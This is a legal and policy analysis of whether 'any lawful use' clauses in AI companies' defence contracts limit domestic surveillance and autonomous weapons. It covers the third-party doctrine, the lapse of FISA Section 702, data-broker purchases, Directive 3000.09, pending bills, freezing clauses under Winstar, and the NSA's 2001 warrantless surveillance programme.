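Employment records can sometimes show whether a structure works, which interviews cannot. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined federal workforce data from 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey of when each had adopted various diversity measures. They could then compare the share of women and Black employees in management before and after each change.

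Diversity training and evaluations of managers' performance on diversity did the least. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made particular people responsible for results, for example by appointing diversity staff or a task force. Training and mentoring also worked better where employers had done this. Some programmes had stronger effects at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, which typically put a manager in charge of compliance.

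These results rule out a crude version of Edelman's argument, in which every compliance structure is for show, but they make judges' deference to such structures look worse. Judges could safely infer fair treatment from the presence of these structures if all of them worked, and might eventually notice if none did. Because some work and others do not, a judge who asks only whether an employer has a diversity programme will give the same credit to a training session that changed nothing as to a task force that changed who became a manager.

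In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), Dobbin and Kalev examined the structures at the centre of *Faragher*, using data from 805 companies over 32 years. They reasoned that women often leave jobs after harassment, so an effective programme should lead to more women in management. Training managers to notice trouble and step in had that result. The number of women managers tended to fall after companies introduced formal grievance procedures, which surveys had linked to retaliation against people who complained.

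Their measure is indirect, since women can leave management or fail to reach it for many reasons. A company may also introduce a procedure because harassment is already getting worse. But if the finding is roughly right, the Supreme Court gave employers legal credit for a procedure that often failed the people it was supposed to protect. A judge who considers a woman's silence unreasonable may also be wrong about the facts, because complaining can be dangerous.

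*Working Law* leaves much of this open. Catherine Albiston, one of Edelman's co-authors on the 2011 study, asks in a review, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, and how power affects which symbols of compliance take hold. The diversity research suggests, in partial answer to her first question, that a structure is more likely to work when a particular person is accountable for the results, especially if somebody outside the organisation is checking.

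### What the theory implies for the word "lawful"

The theory applies most directly to vague legal standards. The limits of a contract that allows "any lawful use" depend on what the law means, and if Edelman is right, the organisations subject to the law help determine its meaning. Their influence grows through ordinary practice, long before a judge or legislator considers the question.

Suppose a rule requires "appropriate" human oversight of a machine's decisions. An organisation has to decide what that means in practice, so its lawyers write a procedure in which a trained official approves each decision on a screen. Other organisations copy it. Years later, someone complains that the officials approve hundreds of decisions an hour and read none of them. The organisation produces its written procedure, training certificates and a log of approvals. If the reviewing body accepts these as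 proof of oversight, clicking a button is now enough to comply, although nobody has amended the rule. The organisation can then truthfully say that it has always acted lawfully.

This weakens the democratic argument for making the law the only limit. Where a statute is vague and judges defer to organisations, unelected compliance staff set part of the limit. The public can still correct them through Congress, which can define the vague term, and through the courts, which can reject an ineffective procedure once someone notices the problem, as the Supreme Court did in Faragher's own case.

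Under the theory, organisations also have much less influence over specific rules than over broad ones. Internal procedures cannot make driving at 70 miles an hour comply with a limit of 55. A contract that named a forbidden use precisely would therefore be harder for either party to reinterpret than one that relied on a broad legal term, even if both covered the same conduct when signed.

If practice feeds back into law, strict interpretations could spread in the same way as lax ones. The privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed also worked with vague rules, and they used them to ask more of their companies than the rules clearly required. A company that promised only to obey the law, but consistently read it strictly and persuaded others to do the same, might eventually change what courts and officials expect of everyone. It would need enough influence to make its reading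 the common one, and competitors who read the law more loosely would make that harder.

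## What the law leaves open on surveillance and autonomous weapons

A company gives up little by deferring to the law if the law already forbids almost everything its red lines cover. OpenAI argued something close to this when it published its contract wording and listed "existing laws that heavily restrict DoW from domestic surveillance" among its reasons for confidence. It is partly right about surveillance, which a lot of law covers, but that law leaves a large gap for data the government buys. Hardly any law deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

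### The Fourth Amendment and records that companies hold

Police who want to search a home normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court decided that this protection largely ends once a person gives information to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it let investigators obtain a suspect's bank records without a warrant, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it did the same for the numbers a suspect had dialled. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, rests on the idea that anyone who shares information with a bank or a phone company accepts the risk that the company will pass it on.

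The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone companies, under a court order that required less than probable cause. The justices ruled five to four that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search and generally needed a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning rested partly on the low cost of phone tracking, which he called "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient compared to traditional investigative tools".

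Astral Codex Ten treats this ruling as the main enforceable exception to the government's freedom to analyse data it has bought. That may overstate the ruling's reach, because the Court called its decision narrow and declined to consider collection for national security. The investigators had also compelled the phone companies to hand over the records, which an agency buying from a broker does not do. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is part of the department, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for buying or using commercial data. A court could still disagree, since a year of someone's movements reveals just as much when the government has bought the data.

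### Foreign intelligence and the lapse of Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs much of the surveillance that agencies carry out for intelligence purposes. Under its ordinary procedure, the government must show a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government would use this procedure to wiretap an American suspected of spying for Russia.

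In 2008, Congress added Section 702, which removed the need for individual orders to target foreigners abroad. Senior officials sent the court a certification describing their procedures, and the court could approve surveillance under it for up to a year. The agencies could then order American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a digest by the news site anoni.net.

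When an American emails a target, the government collects her messages too, and agencies can then search the database for her name. The FBI counted 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Judges disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court supported a warrant requirement in 2019 and a district judge did so in December 2024, but the FISA court has rejected it.

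The House failed to pass a short extension of Section 702 on June 11, 2026, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports, and the section's automatic repeal took effect the next day. Collection continues because existing orders remain in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can go on until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target.

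The administration wants the section restored. It says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the section, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

The repeal shows that the set of lawful uses can shrink as well as grow. If the powers stay lapsed, an all-lawful-uses clause will permit less surveillance of foreigners' messages in April 2027 than it did when OpenAI signed. But the repeal does not affect purchased data, because Section 702 never governed it.

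Executive Order 12333 governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA does not, mostly abroad. An agency that taps a cable overseas under the order may incidentally pick up Americans' messages. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, cited the order when he argued that OpenAI's agreement allows domestic surveillance.

Military operations mostly come under Title 10 of the US Code, while intelligence work and covert action mostly come under Title 50. Fortune reports that OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan told a colleague that the contract does not cover the intelligence agencies' Title 50 work. But the Defense Intelligence Agency works under both titles, and legal scholars find the line between them increasingly blurry. Even with such an exclusion, a military unit could still use the system to analyse bought data in support of an operation. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy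 & Technology said the exclusion would reduce the ways the department could use the system but would not solve the problem.

### Ranking five million people by their protests

Suppose a defence agency buys a year of phone location and browsing records on five million people in the United States and asks a model to rank those people by how often they attend protests.

FISA mostly does not apply when an agency buys records, because the agency intercepts nothing. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops phone and email companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. But it lets them sell those records to private buyers, and a broker can resell them to the agency. Many phone apps fall outside the act. The department's rules for its intelligence units treat information that the public can buy as publicly available. AI does not change how the law treats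 these purchases, but it makes the data more valuable to the agency.

**Putting names to phones.** Brokers often sell location records under an advertising number instead of a name. The owner is usually easy to identify, because a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office probably belongs to somebody who lives and works there. None of the laws described so far clearly prevents an agency from making that match. At ten minutes per phone, matching five million phones by hand would take about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 analysts working full-time for a year. Ordinary software can already make the easy matches in bulk, and an AI model can also take on difficult ones, such as telling apart flatmates who work in the same building.

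**Ranking the people.** Counting how often a phone was near a protest does not require AI either. But the count includes reporters, office workers and residents of the square as well as protesters. A model could use browsing records to separate them, for example by identifying who had opened a page of instructions for marchers that morning. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about text messages. A model can search by meaning, so it can find a message that discusses a dissident without naming him, which a keyword search would miss.

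The ranking is also the part of the project that the law comes closest to prohibiting. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, which include peaceful protest. Department rules also bar its intelligence units from collecting information about Americans solely to monitor such activity. Astral Codex Ten's claim that the government may lawfully give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score therefore seems too strong if the score depends on protest activity.

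However, the Privacy Act has an exception for records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The agency could claim that it was investigating threats to military bases and that monitoring protest was therefore not its sole purpose. It might also rename the ranking a "risk of unrest" score, which would be easier to defend than a list of protesters.

The people on the list might never find out, and those who suspected it could struggle to get a court to hear their case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), activists sued over the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four because the activists claimed only that the monitoring discouraged them from speaking, not that it had done them any specific harm.

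The usual legal protections apply once officials act against someone on the list. They need probable cause to arrest her and normally a warrant to search her home, and they cannot punish her for peaceful protest. But they could still use the list to decide whom to investigate.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a hypothetical system that searches for possible crimes in bought data, public camera footage, mortgage applications and other information the government lawfully holds, then obtains warrants for more information. The system would probably find thousands of real crimes, and a malicious government could pursue its opponents' crimes while ignoring its allies'. Each case might look lawful on its own, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

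Amodei's claim that the law was not written for AI surveillance is most convincing about the cost of surveillance. Justice Samuel Alito made a related point about GPS tracking in *United States v. Jones* (2012), writing that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". An agency that needs 400 analysts has to pay them, and some may object or tell a journalist. Using a model could remove most of that cost and most of the people who might object, without any change in the law.

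Courts may respond by extending *Carpenter*. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled eight to seven that Baltimore's police had probably violated the Fourth Amendment by using aerial photographs of the city to trace people's movements. The majority objected to what the police could deduce from the images as a whole, and that reasoning might apply to a model's analysis of location records. But Baltimore had hired the planes that took the pictures, so the ruling applies less clearly to data that already exists and is for sale.

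### How far the law keeps the military out of domestic policing

Defenders of the all-lawful-uses clause can reply that the law restricts the military more heavily at home than almost any other part of the government. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 prohibits using regular forces for domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it, so soldiers cannot normally arrest people or search homes. The Fourth Amendment also limits when officials may use deadly force. Using a drone that chose its own targets over an American city would therefore almost certainly be illegal in ordinary circumstances.

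This reply is much weaker against the protest ranking. Courts have usually distinguished direct policing from indirect help, such as lending equipment or sharing information. Another statute expressly lets the military give civilian police relevant information gathered during normal operations. An agency could argue that both the courts' distinction and this statute allow it to pass on a list of names. Even direct policing is allowed under some exceptions, notably the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops to suppress unrest. The Posse Comitatus Act also does not restrict civilian agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security, which can buy the same data.

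OpenAI's claim about heavy restrictions is therefore accurate for soldiers on the street but misleading for analysts searching a database. Its March 2 wording on commercially acquired data could matter so much because it addresses database searches, where the law leaves the most room.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The law regulates the use of force in general, but Astral Codex Ten's writers know of only department policy that regulates autonomous weapons in particular. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its main requirements are these:

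- Designers must make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.
- The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions and train the people who will use it.
- Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins, and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, including guns that protect ships from incoming missiles.
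- The deputy secretary may waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it does not define "appropriate". The government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of a single weapon.

On a ship under missile attack, appropriate judgement might mean that a sailor switches on the gun and watches it fire. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty desert might choose the area and the hours, then let the drone choose the tanks. If the tanks moved into a town, she might need to approve each attack, but no rule in the directive settles this. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the institution that decides what is appropriate also wants to use the weapon. Edelman found that organisations are most able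 to shape vague standards like this one.

The directive may also have changed. On June 5, 2026, Trump told the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to provide an updated version within 90 days, by September 3. It is unclear whether the department has issued it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer note that the president's memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" but does not specify who would carry it out. Later in June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that the change would put civilians at greater risk and asked how the new version would protect Americans from autonomous weapons.

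### What the law of armed conflict adds

The law of armed conflict binds the military regardless of the directive or a supplier's contract. It comes from treaties and customary rules that states accept as binding. Three of its principles matter most here. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction). They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). They must also take feasible steps to avoid harming civilians (precaution).

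These principles rule out a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, but they do not clearly rule out a machine that chooses among lawful targets. Suppose a drone attacks any enemy radar it detects, and the enemy puts a radar on a hospital roof. The commander should have planned for that possibility before launch, perhaps by keeping the drone away from towns. If she did so carefully, she may have acted lawfully even though nobody reviewed the attack itself.

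Proportionality requires someone to weigh lives against military advantage, a judgement many lawyers doubt a machine can make. How close to the strike a person must make it is disputed. The department holds that the legal duties fall on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon. On that view, they could make the judgement hours before the strike, although the situation may have changed by the time the drone arrives.

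Most of the military's current AI targeting does not involve autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could process before the Maven system. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Teams work in parallel, so they could have spent much longer on each one, but the pace still raises doubts about how carefully anyone checked the targets. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

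Neither a ban on fully autonomous weapons nor the directive's senior review of them covers a model that suggests strikes if a person approves each one, however quickly. The duty of precaution still applies. One strike in that war hit a school in the city of Minab, and according to reporting cited by Just Security, commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence was outdated. If so, they may have broken the law, whatever part AI played.

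### The bills that would write limits into statute

In March, six U.S. senators wrote to AI companies, complaining that an "any lawful use" standard creates "unacceptable reputational risk and legal uncertainty" for American companies. By June, four of the six had put forward their own bills. New statutes would reduce this legal uncertainty by specifying more of what is lawful.

| Proposal | Main limits | Status in late 2026 |
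|---|---|---|
| Senate version of the annual defence bill | Rules on autonomous weapons; ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons; some limits on domestic surveillance | Approved by committee in June; in negotiations with the House in November |
| House version of the annual defence bill | Requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons | Passed by the House; in the same negotiations |
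| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Prohibits certain military uses of AI, with a waiver for "extraordinary circumstances" | Not enacted |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | Clear chain of command; testing with civilians realistically present | Not enacted |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Oversight of military AI; ban on its use in nuclear targeting | Not enacted |

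The Senate defence bill has the best chance of changing the law, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Its AI provisions largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

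On weapons, the bill would write the directive's review process into statute, so the department could no longer drop it by rewriting its own policy. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selected targets. An inspector could check these features, but they don't settle how long a person must spend on each decision. The department could also still rewrite the policies that the bill requires it to follow.

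The office that would test these systems may also lack the means to do so, because the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, called the bill a step forward but warned that it might only preserve "the appearance of human control" without ways to hold people accountable.

The surveillance provision is harder to judge. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would ban using AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That sounds broad enough to stop the protest ranking, but the Arms Control Association found the text less specific than rival Democratic proposals. A vague ban would let the department's lawyers decide whether analysing bought data counts as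 monitoring.

Congress came closer to directly restricting purchases from data brokers in 2024, when the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but it never became law. The same year, a separate amendment to require warrants for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*, by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, cites two current bills from senators that would address the purchases, the SAFE Act and the Government Surveillance Reform Act.

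These issues are now part of the negotiations over the defence bill, whose final text the House and Senate had not settled as of November 18. One Republican senator wanted to use the bill to restore Section 702. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate, and asked Congress to require warrants and end the purchases. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by early January. Democrats, who wrote most of the military AI bills, won both houses in November and will control the next Congress. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and in June he ordered the department to remove barriers to AI.

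A new statute would also reach the companies that negotiated the least. If Congress banned the protest ranking, the ranking would no longer be a "lawful government purpose" under Google's contract once the ban took effect, and Google would not need to renegotiate the contract.

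## Which day's law counts and who decides what it says

Changes in the law would automatically change what Google's contract allows only if "lawful" means lawful on the day the department uses the model. In that case, a new statute would tighten the contract and a repeal would loosen it. OpenAI has publicly described its own agreement differently. It wrote in February that even if the government changes its laws or policies, use of its systems "must still remain aligned with the current standards reflected in the agreement". That would keep the rules the same when laws or policies change, which is one of the four things a commitment can add to the law.

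An X user asked which provision did this, and OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan replied with the paragraph on weapons. The user pointed out that the paragraph mentions only "applicable law", and asked whether the department took this to mean the law at signing or the law at the time of the act. Mulligan answered that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing, which described OpenAI's understanding but not the department's. A court would normally look for a meaning both parties shared or, if there was none, the ordinary meaning of the words.

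### The ordinary meaning of "lawful"

Howard and Versweyveld think OpenAI's reading is wrong, and a guest post on Astral Codex Ten calls it highly non-standard. Howard and Versweyveld rely partly on *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a U.S. Supreme Court case about free train passes. In 1871, a railway collision in Kentucky injured a couple named Mottley, and the railway settled their claim by promising them free passes for life. It kept the promise until Congress passed a law in 1906 that barred railways from accepting anything but money for most interstate journeys. The Court refused to make the railway issue more passes, although the agreement had been valid in 1871. It reasoned that people could otherwise defeat a statute by making contracts before Congress passed it.

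Howard and Versweyveld infer from *Mottley* that a contract cannot lock in the law as it stood at signing. But the case supports this only when a new law forbids what the contract requires. The Mottleys wanted the railway to do something that Congress had banned. If Congress instead permits a kind of surveillance that it used to forbid, the department can obey both the new statute and a contract that still rules out that surveillance by not using OpenAI's model for it. *Mottley* would become relevant again if Congress ordered the department to use the model that way, or outlawed such restrictions in military contracts.

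Their better argument is that lawyers who want only the laws in force at signing to govern an agreement add a clause saying so, called a freezing or stabilisation clause. Nobody would need such a clause if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. These clauses appear mainly in international investment deals, where a company fears that a foreign government will change the rules after it has built a mine or a power station. The experts whom Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen one in an American government purchase, and the text that OpenAI published does not contain one.

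The choice of date affects a contract that covers both law and department policy as follows:

| Change after signing | If the rules on the day of use count | If the rules at signing count |
|---|---|---|
| Congress forbids a use | The contract forbids it too | The use is illegal whatever the contract permits |
| Congress permits a use that it used to forbid | The contract permits it too | The use still breaches the contract |
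| The department tightens a directive | Ignoring the new rule also breaches the contract | Officials must obey the new rule, but ignoring it may not breach the contract |
| The department relaxes a directive | The contract permits more | The old rule still applies to this supplier's model |

A company that wants protection in every row would have to ask for the stricter of the two sets of rules.

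### When the government breaks a promise by changing the law

Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a proper freezing clause would bind the government even if OpenAI had obtained one. They cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of mortgage lenders, known as thrifts, were failing. The government had insured their deposits and could not afford to pay out on all of them, so regulators encouraged healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones.

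The buyers took on debts far larger than the assets they acquired. In return, regulators let them count the shortfall as an asset, called "supervisory goodwill", towards the capital that the law required every thrift to hold. Without this, one buyer, Glendale, would have been insolvent by about $460 million on completing the purchase. In 1989, Congress passed a law that ended this treatment. Regulators then seized two of the three thrifts in the case for having too little capital.

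Seven of the nine justices ruled that the government had to pay damages. Congress was free to change the law, and the thrifts did not ask to be exempted from the new one. But the regulators had promised them a particular treatment, and the government was liable when it could no longer provide it. Justice David Souter borrowed an example from the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow agrees to bear the loss if it stays dry, even though he cannot control the weather.

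Howard and Versweyveld are only half right to present the case as a defeat for OpenAI's reading. One of the thrifts had promised to comply with "all applicable statutes", which they compare to OpenAI's "consistent with applicable law". The Court did read the phrase as covering future statutes, but the duty to comply fell on the thrift, and the Court added that the clause did not stop the thrift from arguing that the new law had put the government in breach. Howard and Versweyveld also quote Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that governments "do not ordinarily agree to curtail their sovereign or legislative powers". Scalia, however, found this presumption overcome because the government had promised, in unmistakable terms, to regulate the thrifts in a particular way in future.

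The government can also invoke the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it generally does not owe damages when a "public and general" act, such as an embargo, happens to prevent it from keeping a contract. A federal appeals court wrote in 2008 that the doctrine is "inherent in every government contract". The defence failed in *Winstar*, but the justices disagreed about why. Souter thought the 1989 law was partly an attempt to escape bad bargains and so was not a truly general act. Only two other justices joined him on this, as the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* explains. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted a narrower reason, that the government cannot treat a change in the law as an unforeseen event when the contract assigned the risk of that change.

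A clearly written freezing clause might therefore be worth something, although it could only make the government pay damages for a change in the law, not prevent one. An AI company might not receive much. The thrifts could point to ruined businesses. If the department used OpenAI's model for surveillance that Congress had just legalised, OpenAI might lose some customers and staff, but it would struggle to prove how much that had cost. The people under surveillance would lose more, but they are not parties to the contract. OpenAI and the department could agree on the damages in advance, but courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that works as a punishment. The right to end the contract would probably be worth more to OpenAI than damages.

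### When the department rewrites its own policy

Much of what OpenAI's contract cites is the executive branch's own policy, and a contract should be able to hold the government to one version of a policy more easily than to one version of a statute. If the department promises to use one company's model only under the 2023 version of a directive, it limits only its use of that product. Congress can still legislate, and the department can still rewrite the directive for every other system it owns.

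Courts have enforced comparable terms, and the U.S. Supreme Court cited two examples with approval in *Winstar*. In one, a satellite company's contract incorporated the government's policy on space shuttle launches as it stood at signing. An appeals court read this as the government's promise to bear the costs if the policy changed. In the other, a contract incorporated the safety regulations then in force, and the government had to pay the extra cost of meeting newer ones. Under both rulings, the agency could still change its policy if it paid.

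OpenAI's best evidence that it has such a term is the date in its sentence on testing, which cites Directive 3000.09 "(dtd 25 January 2023)". Howard and Versweyveld read this as only describing current policy. The government made the same argument about its documents in *Winstar*, and the Court called it "fundamentally implausible". But the Court had two reasons that may not apply to OpenAI. The thrifts' contracts expressly made those documents part of the agreement, and it would have been irrational for Glendale, one of the thrifts, to stake its existence on a policy that regulators could change the next day. OpenAI has not shown that its contract contains a similar clause, and the company could survive a change to a weapons directive, so the date may be there only to identify the document.

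Even on OpenAI's reading, the date would freeze very little of the law that the contract cites. It appears in a sentence about testing. The limit on autonomous weapons depends on what "Department policy requires", with no date, and the surveillance paragraph cites "applicable" directives. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the FISA Act of 1978 are parts of the statutes' names and don't tie the contract to the original texts. Congress has amended FISA repeatedly since 1978. The contract also gives no date for Executive Order 12333, which George W. Bush amended in July 2008.

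The testing sentence could still matter soon, because in June Trump ordered an update to the directive. If the new version required less testing, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 requirements still applied to its model. Its case would be much stronger if the contract stated that later amendments do not reduce those requirements.

### Who decides whether a use is lawful

Whichever day's law applies, agencies rely on the government's own lawyers to interpret it. An officer who is unsure whether a use is legal asks a lawyer in her own organisation. Harder questions go up to the agency's general counsel, and the hardest may go to the Office of Legal Counsel, a small office in the Justice Department that writes opinions for the attorney general, the White House and other agencies. Executive agencies normally treat its opinions as binding. Many of these opinions are secret, so a supplier may not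 know that there is one about its product.

Someone who thinks an opinion is wrong can challenge it in court only if she has standing. Like the activists in *Laird v. Tatum*, she must prove that the conduct she complains of has injured her or is about to. This is very hard with secret surveillance, because its targets do not know about it. According to Astral Codex Ten, judges have declined for lack of standing to hear challenges to the claim that the president has inherent power to order foreign intelligence surveillance. The claim became the executive's standard legal argument without a court ever settling it.

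A supplier's one advantage is that, as a party to the contract, it can sue for breach without proving that anyone spied on it. But it first has to find out what the department did. If the contract forbids only unlawful uses, the supplier must then persuade a judge that the government's lawyers misread the law.

### The surveillance programme that began in 2001

On October 4, 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to carry out electronic surveillance inside the United States without court orders. The agency could intercept international calls and emails if it had reason to believe one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected, in bulk, phone and internet records showing who had contacted whom. Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days.

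Two official accounts describe what happened. The first is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which Congress required and which the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies wrote together. The second is the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report*, a classified working draft. The ACLU's *Draft NSA IG Report* (2013) dates the draft to March 2009 and its release to June 2013.

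FISA appeared to forbid the interceptions, since Congress had made it the exclusive means of conducting such surveillance. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, argued that the act would be unconstitutional if it restricted the president like this, and that it merely offered a "safe harbor". He wrote his first opinion directly on the programme on November 2, about a month after it began. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, had already certified the first authorisation on the day he learned of it. Yoo left out a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress intended the act to apply in wartime. He also ignored the leading Supreme Court case on the president's wartime powers.

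Few people could have caught these omissions. Yoo was the only person in his office with access to the programme, and even his supervisor did not know about it. The NSA's general counsel asked to see the opinion, but the vice president's lawyer refused and instead read him a few paragraphs over the phone. The NSA's inspector general later called it "strange" that the agency had to run a legally doubtful programme "without being told the underpinning legal theory".

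The companies that supplied the data knew even less. Between October 2001 and December 2006, the NSA sent them 147 letters asking for help. In the first letters, it told them that the president had authorised the request and that the attorney general had agreed that it was legal. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said it was important for the companies to know that the attorney general had approved. A company's outside lawyer could learn about the programme only with the White House's permission.

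Suppose a software firm had sold the NSA a tool for mapping who calls whom, under a licence for "all lawful purposes". The clause would almost certainly not have kept the tool out of the programme. The attorney general had certified that the programme was lawful, and the firm could not have read his reasoning. It might not have known that the agency was using its tool this way. If it had known, its lawyers could have read FISA and objected, but they would have had to argue that the attorney general was wrong when his view was the government's official legal position.

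Some companies refused to help, and they needed no contract term to do so because the NSA told them that taking part was voluntary. One asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the programme was legal, then stayed out over fears of liability. Another company's general counsel also decided against taking part. When a third company wanted to consult an outside lawyer, the NSA dropped its request for help to avoid telling more people. None of this stopped the programme, because the three companies that agreed at the start could give the agency access to about 81 per cent of international calls into and out of the country.

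### What an explicit prohibition would have changed

Now suppose the firm's licence had forbidden using its tool on the communications of people in the United States without a court order. Whether the NSA had a court order was a question of fact, and it did not have one. Using the tool in the programme would therefore have breached the licence from the first day, even if Yoo's theory of the Constitution was right.

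The wording of a ban would have mattered a great deal. A ban on "domestic surveillance" might have failed because the government described the interceptions as international. A ban on "mass" surveillance might not have covered them either, because the NSA targeted about 37,700 phone numbers and email addresses for their content, and only 8 per cent of the targets were American. A ban on mass surveillance would have fitted the bulk collection of call records better. If OpenAI's March wording had applied in 2001, a government lawyer could have answered that the calls crossed a border and that the attorney general had found the programme consistent with the law.

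Even a well-drafted ban might not have worked. The agency could have used another tool or asked the firm for a waiver, which many executives would have granted that autumn. Two telecommunications companies had contacted the NSA to offer help before Bush signed anything. The agency could also have ignored the licence. A lawyer who thought an act of Congress could not restrain the president in wartime might have thought the same of a software licence, and the firm might never have found out.

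The prohibition would still have given the firm a chance to refuse, provided that somebody at the NSA read the licence and took it seriously. The agency would have needed the firm's agreement to go ahead, whereas under the all-lawful-uses clause it could have relied on a certification from its own side.

### How the programme changed

A defender of the all-lawful-uses clause can reply that the government eventually corrected itself without help from suppliers. After Yoo left in 2003, two other Justice Department lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found serious errors in his opinions. By March 2004, they and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, had concluded that parts of the programme lacked legal support. Comey was acting for Ashcroft, who was in intensive care, and refused to approve the next renewal. Gonzales and the president's chief of staff took the document to Ashcroft's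 hospital room, but Ashcroft would not overrule Comey.

Bush renewed the programme the next day anyway, with Gonzales certifying it instead. Gonzales told the Justice Department that the president had settled the interpretation of the law for the whole executive branch. Goldsmith accepted that this bound Comey too. So the programme was still officially lawful, even though the department's own lawyers thought parts of it had no legal basis. The NSA's next letters to the companies said the president's counsel had approved the programme, whereas earlier letters had named the attorney general. A careful company lawyer might have noticed the change, but the three main suppliers carried on.

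Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and within a week Bush agreed to modify the programme. He stopped the bulk collection of internet records that month. *The New York Times* revealed the interceptions in December 2005, and by early 2007 the government was conducting them under orders from the FISA court. In January 2009 the Office of Legal Counsel disowned some of its early opinions, including one in which Yoo had claimed that FISA did not restrict the president's wartime surveillance. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

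This is good evidence that internal lawyers can stop an unlawful practice, even against the president's wishes, but weaker evidence that a supplier can safely leave it to them to decide what is lawful. The first significant correction took nearly two and a half years and depended on the White House agreeing to let new lawyers see the programme. Courts did little to speed things up. A federal judge ruled against the interceptions in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case the following year for lack of standing, because the journalists, lawyers and scholars who had sued could not prove that the NSA had listened to them.

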